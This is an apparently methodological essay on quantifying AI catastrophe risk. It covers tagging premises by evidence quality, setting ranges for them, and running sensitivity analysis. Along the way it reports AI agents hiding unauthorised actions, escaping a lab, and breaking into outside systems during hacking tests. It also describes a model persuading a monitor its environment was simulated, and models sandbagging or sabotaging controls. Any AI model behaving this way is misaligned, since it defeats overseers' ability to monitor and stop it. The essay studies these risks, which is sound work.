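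The finer scores also have drawbacks. They need a panel of people who understand the matrix, and those people can still disagree about how to apply it. Under rigour, for example, tests of AI agents could earn 3 as the best available practice in an immature discipline, or 2 as an acceptable method with limited consensus on its reliability. Adding the scores also treats the four criteria as equally important, so a well-chosen measure that nobody has validated could get the same total of 7 as a poorly chosen one that has been validated.

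Three tags lose detail, but they suit judgment-only variation, where the analyst has to decide whether each premise varies or stays fixed. To decide that from a pedigree strength of 0.44, she would need a cut-off, which would be as arbitrary as the boundary between two tags and harder for a reader to check. A sensible compromise is to tag every premise and keep pedigree scores for those that most affect the result or whose tag is disputed. Analysts can also plot the scores against each premise's influence to find the weak points worth fixing.

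### GRADE and evidence that no longer fits

GRADE is the equivalent system for medical evidence. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers can then raise the rating for a large effect, or lower it for faults such as bias, imprecision and indirectness. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* gives the full list of faults.

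Evidence is indirect when its patients, treatment, comparison or outcome don't match those in the question. A similar mismatch separates an extrapolated premise from a measured one. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of evidence that became indirect after it was collected. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants took over, and laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised these much less well. Nobody had found a mistake in the trials, but patients now had a different virus, so the panel treated the trials as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. A new AI model can make last year's evaluations indirect in the same way, so the note beside each tag needs a date.

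Unlike a GRADE rating, which reviewers lower when there are too few data to give a precise answer, a tag doesn't depend on precision. Precision belongs in the premise's range, so P1 counts as measured even though it rests on only four events.

Guyatt and colleagues also warn that guideline panels sometimes conclude there is no evidence when they mean no direct evidence. One study of recommendations that panels had labelled as expert opinion found that most rested on indirect evidence. Analysts of AI risk could easily make the same error. An AI researcher who offers 0.3 as "just my opinion" may be remembering a particular test, so it is worth asking which one before tagging the premise as judged.

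### Three claims about mostly aligned models

The tests are harder to apply to real arguments than to an invented table. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, asks for opinions on three claims, which in short are:

1. On the vast majority of inputs they see in practice, current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and their users intend.
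2. Given claim 1, this will stay true through to early superintelligences.
3. Even if people only ever build such systems, the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment is above 10%, because of how the systems behave on the few remaining inputs.

RohanS gives claim 1 about 90% and claim 2 about 80%, "off the top of my head". He believes claim 3 but sees a 20% chance that he will change his mind within six months.

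The 90% for claim 1 is judged, because it doesn't come from a count, even though claim 1 looks like the best candidate for a measured premise because it concerns systems people already use. Other informed people who have looked at similar systems disagree. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that they often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder or larger tasks. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned".

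An AI company could do better by having people rate a random sample of real conversations. It would first have to define "reasonable balance" and replace "try to" with something a rater can observe. The sample might also show that Claim 1 and Redwood's complaint are both true because they are about different sets of inputs. If 2% of inputs were difficult tasks and the systems cheated on half of those, they would still behave well on 99% of all inputs.

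Claim 2 is also judged. The evhub post shows why it needs its own number, since its author is positive about current models but very worried about future ones. Evaluations of several generations of models could in principle make the claim extrapolated. However, the transfer assumption would then have to cover systems far more capable than any tested, and many people would reasonably say that such evaluations barely constrain the claim.

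Claim 3 is judged. Its 20% is a forecast of whether RohanS will change his mind, not the probability that the claim is false. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same discussion, disagrees with RohanS on this claim. He thinks most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. He also thinks, though not confidently, that systems that only rarely have bad goals make that outcome more likely but probably don't double its chance.

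Multiplying the three claims as a rough chain, with 10% as the minimum in claim 3, gives a risk of at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 7.2% by this route. Every factor is judged, so a test that varies only the judged premises would leave no part of the figure fixed.

### How tags go wrong

A premise that rests on opinion is judged, even if the opinion is expressed as a number or run through a model. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably obey the people in charge of them. According to the post, its ranges mix gut estimates with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Because those inputs are judged, the weakest-step rule classifies the model's output as judged too.

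Readers can easily miss such a warning when others repeat the figure without it. Costanza and colleagues observe that people outside a field tend to assume a number is good once researchers have released it. People can make the same mistake with surveys. A survey of a thousand experts counts opinions, so it can support a measured claim about what experts think, but a premise about AI that takes its probability from the survey is still judged.

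Treating a judged premise as worthless is just as wrong. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* correctly points out that adding a percentage to a guess about extinction makes it "seem math-based". It then calls such predictions science fiction, though it adds that dismissing the underlying fears completely would be unwise. A lack of data doesn't make a claim false, and some arguments are strong without any. Suppose a company's monitoring system receives only what the agents choose to report. The premise that it will miss an action they leave out is judged, but it deserves a probability near 1 even without an experiment.

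An analyst who finds no sabotage in 100 past deployments has measured only the absence of *recorded* sabotage, which isn't enough to tag "the agents don't sabotage their monitoring" as measured. If the true rate were 2% per deployment, there would still be a 13% chance of no sabotage in 100 deployments. If staff noticed only half of the cases at that rate, there would be a 37% chance that they recorded none. To infer that no sabotage occurred, she also needs to know how much of it her staff would have caught.

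The summer of 2026 shows how long that gap can last. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, that OpenAI acknowledged this only at the end of July, and that the full extent emerged in August. They argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have reason to stress the delay. But an outsider who relied on OpenAI's public statements in June would have counted no escapes, although they were already happening.

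People can also choose tags to get the answer they want. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) lists inflating or deflating uncertainties "according to expedience" among the abuses of mathematical models in policy. Tags make this easy because the calculation varies only the judged premises. If the developer wanted its estimate to look stable, it could hold one discussion exercise about shutting down agents, call it an evaluation and retag P5 as extrapolated, so that only P3 would vary. A critic who wanted the estimate to look like guesswork could retag P2 and P4 as judged. The simplest protection is to settle the tags and write the notes that justify them before anyone runs the calculation.

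### Two taggers, working separately

A second person should tag the premises without seeing the first person's tags, and the published estimate should show where the two sets of tags differ. Nobody has tested how well people agree on these three tags, but medical researchers have studied agreement on GRADE ratings in some detail.

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports the most encouraging result. Ten students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two raters going by impression scored 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the working group. With GRADE, the figures rose to 0.66 and 0.72, which suggests that explicit rules helped a good deal and that expertise alone didn't. With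 four raters the figures were 0.84 and 0.79, but having pairs discuss the evidence and submit a joint rating brought no improvement. If that holds for tags, adding a third independent tagger would improve reliability more than having two taggers discuss their ratings at length.

Mustafa and colleagues trained their raters first, and other studies have found less agreement. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity*, tested a related scheme and found that experienced reviewers could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Reviewers agreed less when they had to rely on qualitative judgment, and evidence that seemed to show no difference between treatments was a particular concern. Premises about safety may raise the same problem, because the evidence for them is often that nothing happened.

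The most worrying result, and the one closest to tagging premises, comes from *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, in which two reviewers independently graded 51 outcomes. They agreed on whether the evidence was direct in only 41% of cases, because one of them rated everything as direct. Deciding whether a premise is measured or extrapolated is much the same task. A tagger has to decide whether last year's agents, or another department's, are the ones the premise is about, and a lenient tagger could say yes every time.

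The usual statistic for agreement on categories is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would get by chance. Suppose that a second tagger agrees with the developer on everything except P4, which she calls judged. They agree on four premises out of five, or 0.8. The developer used measured once, extrapolated twice and judged twice, and she used them once, once and three times. If each had dealt out those tags at random, they would have matched on

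(1/5 × 1/5) + (2/5 × 1/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 0.36

of the premises. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

(0.8 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69

With only five premises, one more disagreement would change this figure a lot, so the developer shouldn't publish it by itself. A review of reviews, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, reports kappa for each pair of its raters. For GRADE, the values range from 0.5 to 1, which readers couldn't tell from the average of 0.75.

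For a short chain, printing the disputed premise with both reasons is better still. The developer tags P4 as extrapolated because staff failed to stop the agent in 12 of 40 exercises. The second tagger thinks an agent acting on orders reveals almost nothing about one with its own aim, so in her view the exercises barely constrain the probability. The developer can keep its tag, but it should also show how the final estimate changes when P4 varies freely.

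## Giving each premise a central value and a range

Each premise needs a tag and a range that shows how wrong its number could be. The method for setting the range depends on the tag. For a measured premise, the analyst can calculate the range almost mechanically from the count behind the number. For an extrapolated premise, the analyst starts from a test result and widens the range, because real use may differ from the test. For a judged premise, both the number and the range come only from people's opinions.

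### Ranges for counts

The four actions in the developer's logs gave P1 a central value of 0.9, but four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 5.2 actions a year, so the chance of at least one in a year could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.99.

Suppose the developer narrows the range by obtaining logs from 100 other companies, each of which ran the same agents for a year with the same permissions on similar work. In 90 of the 100 deployments, the agents took at least one consequential unauthorised action. The central value is still 0.9. The premise also still counts as measured, like an insurer's estimate based on records of other drivers, provided the deployments really are alike.

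To find the range, the developer asks which true probabilities would make 90 out of 100 an unsurprising result. If the true probability were 0.84, a result of 90 or more would come up only about one time in 20. If it were 0.94, a result of 90 or fewer would be about as rare. The 90% range therefore runs from about 0.84 to 0.94. For k deployments out of n, Wilson's formula gives both ends:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

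where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. Many textbooks start with a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 0.85 to 0.95. It fails near 0 and 1. If all of ten deployments had produced an unauthorised action, it would put the probability at exactly 1 with no uncertainty, whereas Wilson's formula gives 0.79 to 1.

Both formulas assume the deployments are independent. If a single flaw in their shared model caused most of the 90 cases, the logs contain less information than 100 independent trials would, and the range is too narrow.

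### When the count is zero

The safety analyst with the 2% estimate found no recorded sabotage in 100 past deployments. If the true rate per deployment is p, the chance of seeing none in n deployments is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

So 100 clean deployments are compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 3%. She would need 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%.

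She can't use zero as the central value, because multiplying by zero would make the whole estimate zero. One convention, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/102, or about 1%.

If staff detect only a fraction d of cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so a detection rate of one half raises it from 3% to 6%. Poor detection matters much less for P1, because even if unrecorded actions put its true value at the maximum of 1 instead of 0.94, the final estimate would rise by only about a tenth.

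### Searches that miss cases

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left one open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew until extra monitoring revealed it.

Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and they found three such incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

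The count had gone from three to four although nothing new had happened. The first search found three of the four incidents, but this 75% rate is a poor basis for correcting other counts, because the search missed the fourth only because it didn't cover that set of transcripts. Larger searches can also miss certain kinds of incidents. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the most serious of the incidents, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

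The denominator is just as hard to choose. The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. All four involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the last search. Most of those 481 million transcripts offered no opportunity for this kind of break-in, so the second figure isn't reassuring. Four of the seven runs were also repeats of one test in which the same model attacked the same target, so treating them as independent would make any interval too narrow.

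### Widening a test result

P2 rests on 100 simulated years, and the agents hid at least one action in 30 of them. Wilson's formula gives a range of 0.23 to 0.38 for the share the developer would find if it ran many more simulations of the same kind, but the developer needs a range for real work.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, describes a gap between what evaluations measure and what risk models require. Most evaluations use simplified, controlled conditions so that people can compare AI models. They are good at showing that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to encounter it in practice.

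After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious one and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original, did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Sampling error is only about five percentage points either way. The larger uncertainties are that an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rate, and that Anthropic doesn't know how often real work creates the same conditions, such as a task that can't be done within the rules.

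If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can be biased in either direction. The usual worry is that the model will behave better, so that the test understates the risk. But a model that treats a simulation as harmless may also act worse there than it would in real work. In Anthropic's simulation, the model had concluded that the situation was in some way fake in every run with a severely harmful action. Huang and colleagues found that models commonly recognise tests but less commonly act on that recognition. On scales from 0 to 1, their 13 models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotaging controls.

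Incomplete elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, is a more one-sided source of error. It can happen because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model held back. Murray and colleagues point out that it would make the estimates from every risk model that uses the tests too low, and they expect it to outweigh any other parameter if analysts included it explicitly. In the running example it could affect P2 and P4, so the developer should record it in the notes for both.

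Finally, next year's deployment may use a different model from the one tested. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 acted harmfully in 39% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 82%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Using Opus 4.8's rate to predict Mythos 5's would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about two, and using Mythos 5's rate to predict Mythos 5.1's would have given one too high by a factor of about 2.5. Extra training can also change a single model's failure rate. Huang and colleagues retrained a model on its particular weaknesses, and its average failure rate in their scenarios fell from 0.32 to 0.25.

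None of this fixes the width of the range, so the developer has to choose a factor and defend it. For P2, it decides that agents might hide real actions as little as a third as often as simulated ones, or up to twice as often. The sampling error and the transfer error are unlikely both to be at their worst, so instead of adding them it combines them as independent errors on a logarithmic scale. For the lower end:

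√(ln(0.30/0.23)² + ln(3)²) ≈ 1.13, and 0.3 × e^(−1.13) ≈ 0.10

The same calculation gives 0.62 for the upper end, and the developer rounds the range to 0.1 to 0.6. The transfer error alone would have given almost the same range, so running another thousand simulations would waste money.

For P4, staff failed to stop the agent in 12 of 40 exercises, which gives a range of 0.20 to 0.43. The developer also allows a factor of 1.5 either way for transfer. Combining the two ranges gives 0.17 to 0.52, or 0.15 to 0.5 to the nearest 0.05. The developer chose a smaller factor than for P2 because the exercises use the real staff, logs and shutdown procedures, and only the agent is a stand-in. The second tagger, who tagged P4 as judged, would find this range far too narrow, and she may well be right.

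### Predicting one test from another

Huang and colleagues' study is the best evidence so far that test results on loss of control carry over to anything else. But the correlation of 0.84 between their score and the failure rates in longer simulations comes from only 13 models. If those models were a random sample, the 90% range for the correlation would be about 0.60 to 0.94.

The agreement was weaker for predicting which models would fail in which scenarios. The scenarios fall into four groups, including covert scheming and agents conspiring together, and the correlation within each group was between 0.51 and 0.64. Across all four groups it was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. A developer usually wants to know about one model in one setting, so this weaker correlation is the more relevant one.

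Even a perfect correlation would leave most of the transfer assumption unsupported. Suppose two models fail in 20% and 40% of simulated cases, but in 0.2% and 0.4% of comparable real ones. The simulation ranks them correctly and shows that the second fails twice as often, yet its rates are a hundred times too high. The study supports a claim such as "a model that does badly in short tests will do badly in long ones", but for P2 the developer assumes that the failure *rate* carries over from a simulation to real work.

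The scenarios also prompt the models to misbehave. In one of the team's published examples, the agent was instructed to keep a hidden copy of some malicious code while appearing to delete it. A failure there shows that the model will follow a harmful instruction and conceal what it did, but not that it would decide to do so unprompted. The team accepts that more realistic simulations are needed, and explains that nobody can safely observe real cases.

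### Asking experts

For premises that rest on judgment, the usual method is structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting estimates from experts. Murray and colleagues use one called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The experts first make estimates individually, then discuss them as a group and revise them. The analyst then combines the revised estimates.

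Each expert gives four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The analyst can also use the fourth number to convert everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence.

P5 shows how the developer converts an 80% range to a 90% one. The premise rests on a written argument whose author gives a best guess of 0.1 and says she is 80% confident in a range of 0.02 to 0.4. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 90% range is 1.28 times as wide as an 80% one. Stretching the lower side by that much would take it just below zero, which is impossible for a probability, so the developer stretches the odds instead. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, and 0.02 means odds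 of 1 to 49, which are 5.4 times lower. Raising 5.4 to the power of 1.28 gives about 8.8, so the new lower end has odds of 1 to 79, or a probability of 0.012. The same method gives an upper end of 0.53. The developer rounds these to 0.01 and 0.5.

Murray and colleagues also give their experts practice questions and have experienced forecasters probe their reasoning during the discussion. To check that one reviewer was paying attention, they sent him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. He was a cybersecurity expert and could compare the numbers with real attacks. The same test would not work on P3, because nobody knows which values are false. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no data to calibrate against, and the premises tagged as judged are the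 ones that lack such data.

The procedure is also slow and requires people with a rare combination of skills. One of Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models can take them up to a month of part-time work. A small team could do a reduced version in an afternoon by having three people write down their four numbers before anyone speaks.

### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

Suppose the three researchers behind P3 do this, and that after discussion and conversion to 90% confidence their answers are as follows.

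| Researcher | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The three researchers' best guesses average 0.2, which is the premise's central value. Averaging the ends of their ranges in the same way would be a mistake. The resulting range, 0.09 to 0.35, excludes two of the three best guesses, so it makes the group look more certain than it is.

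The range for P3 should reflect both the disagreement among researchers, whose best guesses run from 0.05 to 0.4, and each researcher's own doubt. The developer therefore uses a mixture, the distribution produced by picking a researcher at random and then drawing a value from that person's range. About 97% of the mixture lies between 0.02 and 0.6, the lowest and highest ends in the table, and the developer adopts this as the range for P3. It is a little wider than 90% confidence requires, which is a reasonable allowance for overconfidence.

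Murray and colleagues combine their experts in much the same way. When they simulate a whole model, they draw every value from one expert before moving on to the next, so an expert who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the others. This can change the overall estimate. If one expert gives 0.1 for each of two premises and another gives 0.5 for each, multiplying the averages gives 0.09, while averaging the two experts' products gives 0.13.

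Three colleagues who share an office may make the same mistakes, and the spread between their estimates will then be too small. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared two panels of human experts who had answered the same questions about whether AI would help criminals develop malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one panel consistently lower, and a developer that had consulted only one panel wouldn't have seen the difference.

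### Language models as estimators

Human experts are scarce, so several teams have tried using language models in their place. Murray and colleagues give one model five different expert profiles, such as someone who runs simulated attacks professionally, and average its estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares such estimates with those of human experts for one kind of ransomware attack. For probabilities, the models' estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away.

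Lorenz and Fritz asked their simulated panels to predict how often various AI agents had succeeded on hacking benchmarks, so they could check the predictions against known answers. The panels using the two leading models were accurate, with average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Their ranges were much worse, as the true value fell within a simulated expert's plausible range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

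Discussion made the panels look more certain without good reason. In one experiment, profiles running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before they saw a summary of one another's views and by 0.5 afterwards. When Lorenz and Fritz kept the profile and changed the model, the difference was 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. They conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. An analyst who uses language models should therefore use several and keep their first answers.

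Some of their errors look very human. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The simulated experts were asked how much a victim pays if they pay at all, but four out of five on each panel began by multiplying the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the gap mostly disappeared. Almost every question in a premise chain is conditional, so anyone who asks a human or simulated panel about P5 should state that P1 to P4 have already happened.

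The encouraging results give only limited support for using simulated panels on misalignment. The panels agreed with human experts when the answer was close to a known baseline but diverged from them on long-range questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the medians from their two panels differed by a factor of 2.6 for the year 2300 under high warming. P3 and P5 have no known baseline. It is also awkward to ask a language model how likely language models are to seek power. Simulated panels are probably most useful here for finding arguments and ambiguities that the human experts missed.

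### The completed running example

All five premises now have a range.

| Premise | Tag | Central value | Range | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: consequential unauthorised action | Measured | 0.9 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 90 of 100 similar deployments |
| P2: the agents hide one | Extrapolated | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 30 of 100 simulated years, widened for transfer |
| P3: a lasting aim of gaining power | Judged | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.6 | Three researchers' ranges combined |
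| P4: the developer fails to stop it in time | Extrapolated | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.5 | 12 of 40 exercises, widened for transfer |
| P5: irreversible loss of control | Judged | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | One expert's range, stretched to 90% confidence |

The top of the range is 50 times the bottom for P5 and 30 times for P3, compared with 6 times for P2, about 3 for P4 and 1.1 for P1. Judged premises needn't always have the widest ranges. A strong argument can justify a narrow range, and a test with only five runs can leave a very wide one. P5's range comes from a single person, so it reflects only her uncertainty.

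### Are such numbers arbitrary?

Many critics think that numbers like those for P3 and P5 shouldn't exist. In a Breakthrough Journal essay (November 2026), two writers who have spent years examining predictions of environmental disaster, and who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, call for closer scrutiny of the mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They also complain that people have extrapolated from tests far beyond the conditions where the behaviour was observed.

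Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* observes that subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another and needn't match anything in the world. One analyst could put P5 at 0.01 and another at 0.5, both consistently, and that difference alone would make their final estimates differ by a factor of 50. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* contrasts the probability that a bridge will collapse with a personal estimate of 15% for AI catastrophe, and argues that estimates like the second depend on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the event. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares such estimates to an announcement of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which it says nobody would take seriously without seeing the evidence.

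A wide range, such as 0.01 to 0.5, avoids false precision and is still informative if each end has a reason attached. P5 might be as low as 0.01 if the agents run only on machines that staff can physically switch off, and as high as 0.5 if they have usually copied themselves elsewhere before anyone notices. Critics can then dispute these reasons, which is more productive than disputing the numbers alone.

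The second reply is to give up the single number. Under imprecise probability, an opinion is a set of probabilities, and the developer asks which decisions make sense for every probability in the set. Suppose that a shutdown drill is worthwhile whenever P5 exceeds 0.005. The drill is justified at every value in the range, so nobody has to settle whether 0.1 is right. If another safeguard is worthwhile only when P5 exceeds 0.2, the developer can't decide from current opinion and needs evidence.

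Lohn's Belief and Plausibility similarly reflect an expert's reliability. In one of his examples, an expert gives catastrophe a 20% chance and reports no ignorance, but the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. Belief falls to 0.06 and Plausibility rises to 0.76, while the probability stays at 0.2. Lohn warns that the two figures aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts conflict, so the developer shouldn't relabel the ends of its ranges as Belief and Plausibility.

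These replies don't fully answer the objection. The ends of a range are judgments too, and the developer could have written 0.002 for the bottom of P3 as easily as 0.02. Nor can anyone check whether 90% ranges for premises like these contain the truth 90% of the time. The best available test is how well the same experts do on questions with known answers, and P3 may be a different kind of question. The central values are the most open to the objection, because doubling P5 to 0.2 would double the final estimate, and no evidence rules out the higher value. It would therefore be more honest to report the result as "around one in a thousand" than as 0.162%. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly wanted the field to get at least the order of magnitude right.

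The essay's objection to extrapolation also has some force, and it applies to P2 as much as to the judged premises. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in hacking tests that ran without its usual safeguards, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. One could therefore argue that agents might hide real actions a tenth as often as simulated ones, instead of a third as often. The bottom of P2's range would then be about 0.03.

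## Varying only the judged premises: the calculation

The developer in the running example now has a central value and a range for all five premises, so it can work out how much of its final estimate depends on opinion. Two premises are judged: P3, that the agents' hidden actions serve a lasting aim of gaining power, and P5, that this ends in irreversible loss of control. The other three stay at their central values, which multiply to a constant:

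0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081

The final estimate is therefore 0.081 × P3 × P5. With P3 at 0.2 and P5 at 0.1, it comes to 0.162%, as before.

### One premise at a time, then both

The estimate falls to 0.016% with P3 at the bottom of its range, 0.02, and rises to 0.49% with P3 at the top, 0.6. The developer then returns P3 to 0.2 and moves P5 from 0.01 to 0.5, which raises the estimate from 0.016% to 0.81%. If the developer stopped there, it might conclude that the risk stays below 1% whichever judgment is wrong.

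But both judgments could be wrong at once. With both premises at the bottom of their ranges, the estimate is 0.081 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0016%. With both at the top, it is 0.081 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 2.4%.

| Premises that move | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 only | 0.016% | 0.49% | 30 |
| P5 only | 0.016% | 0.81% | 50 |
| P3 and P5 (judged) | 0.0016% | 2.4% | 1,500 |
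| P1, P2 and P4 (measured and extrapolated) | 0.025% | 0.56% | 22 |
| All five | 0.00025% | 8.5% | 34,000 |

Varying the judged premises changes the estimate far more than varying the other three. But the other three, which have data behind them, still produce a 22-fold range, so the developer should publish that row too.

The second tagger considers P4 judged, so she would vary it too. If she accepted any value from 0.05 to 0.95 for the chance that staff fail to stop the agents in time, varying all three judged premises would give estimates from 0.00027% to 7.7%, with the highest roughly three times what it is when P4 is held fixed.

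*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains geometrically why moving one input at a time misses so much. Suppose a model has three inputs whose ranges form the sides of a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it reaches lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube and takes up about half of its volume. The equivalent share is 16% with five inputs and 0.25% with ten. The developer's 2.4% is in a corner, where every input is at an end of its range, so moving one input at a time would not reach it.

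About a third of the 280 highly cited papers in that review made the mistake of varying one input at a time. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found the same mistake in research on the value of being able to delay, expand or abandon an investment. They point out that this method misses joint effects even when a model only multiplies a quantity by a price. The earlier paper on sensitivity auditing by Saltelli and colleagues borrows a comparison with testing a scaffold of linked ladders by shaking only one ladder at a time.

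Combining the extremes of the ranges can also mislead. *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (Balstad, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) warns that varying everything together may produce combinations that could not occur in nature. The developer sees no reason why P3 and P5 couldn't both be high, but it shouldn't call 0.0016% to 2.4% a 90% range, because if the two uncertainties are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both premises lie above the tops of their ranges.

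### A shortcut with logarithms

To get a proper 90% range for the estimate, the developer can use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln(final estimate) = ln P1 + ln P2 + ln P3 + ln P4 + ln P5

For each premise, let L = ln(high/low), the width of its range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that the logarithm of the premise follows a bell curve, in which case the premise itself has a lognormal distribution. A 90% range then covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is (L/3.29)². When uncertainties are independent, their variances add up. The 3.29 appears in every term and cancels, which leaves a simple formula for the share of the variance that comes from judgment:

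judged share = sum of L² over the judged premises / sum of L² over all premises

| Premise | Tag | High divided by low | L | L² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | Judged | 50 | 3.91 | 15.30 | 49% |
| P3 | Judged | 30 | 3.40 | 11.57 | 37% |
| P2 | Extrapolated | 6 | 1.79 | 3.21 | 10% |
| P4 | Extrapolated | 3.3 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 5% |
| P1 | Measured | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04% |

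The judged share is 26.87 / 31.54, or about 85%.

The same sums give the range for the estimate. If only P3 and P5 move, the top of its 90% range is

exp(√26.87) ≈ 178

times the bottom. The middle of a lognormal range is the square root of low times high, which is 0.11 for P3 and 0.071 for P5. Multiplying these by 0.081 gives a median estimate of 0.063%. The range extends from it by a factor of √178, or about 13, in each direction, so it runs from 0.0047% to 0.84%.

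When all five premises vary, the top of the 90% range is 275 times its bottom. In practice, 85% means that settling both judgments would reduce that factor to about 9, while settling the other three premises instead would reduce it only to 178.

Other fields use this shortcut. *What fraction of cellular DNA turnover becomes cfDNA?*, a study of the DNA that cells release into the blood, applies the same formula to multiplied quantities. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) includes an example that estimates the most melamine one-year-olds might consume from contaminated milk powder, by multiplying three uncertain quantities and dividing by body weight. The shortcut gave a median of about 10.7 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, and a 10% chance of exceeding 13.2. It closely matched a full simulation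 at moderately high percentiles, but did worse at low percentiles and overestimated the extreme top ones. The method is exact only if every input is lognormal, and it can't handle a model that both multiplies and adds.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

The developer now has three numbers it could report as its single estimate. The median is 0.063%, the product of the central values is 0.162%, and the mean of the lognormal distribution is 0.22%.

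The mean is higher than the median because errors on a logarithmic scale aren't symmetrical on an ordinary one. Raising 0.063% tenfold adds 0.57 percentage points, while cutting it to a tenth removes only 0.057. If those two cases were equally likely, their average would be 0.32%, about five times the median. For a lognormal distribution the exact relation is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here σ² is 26.87/3.29², or 2.48, so the mean is about 3.5 times the median.

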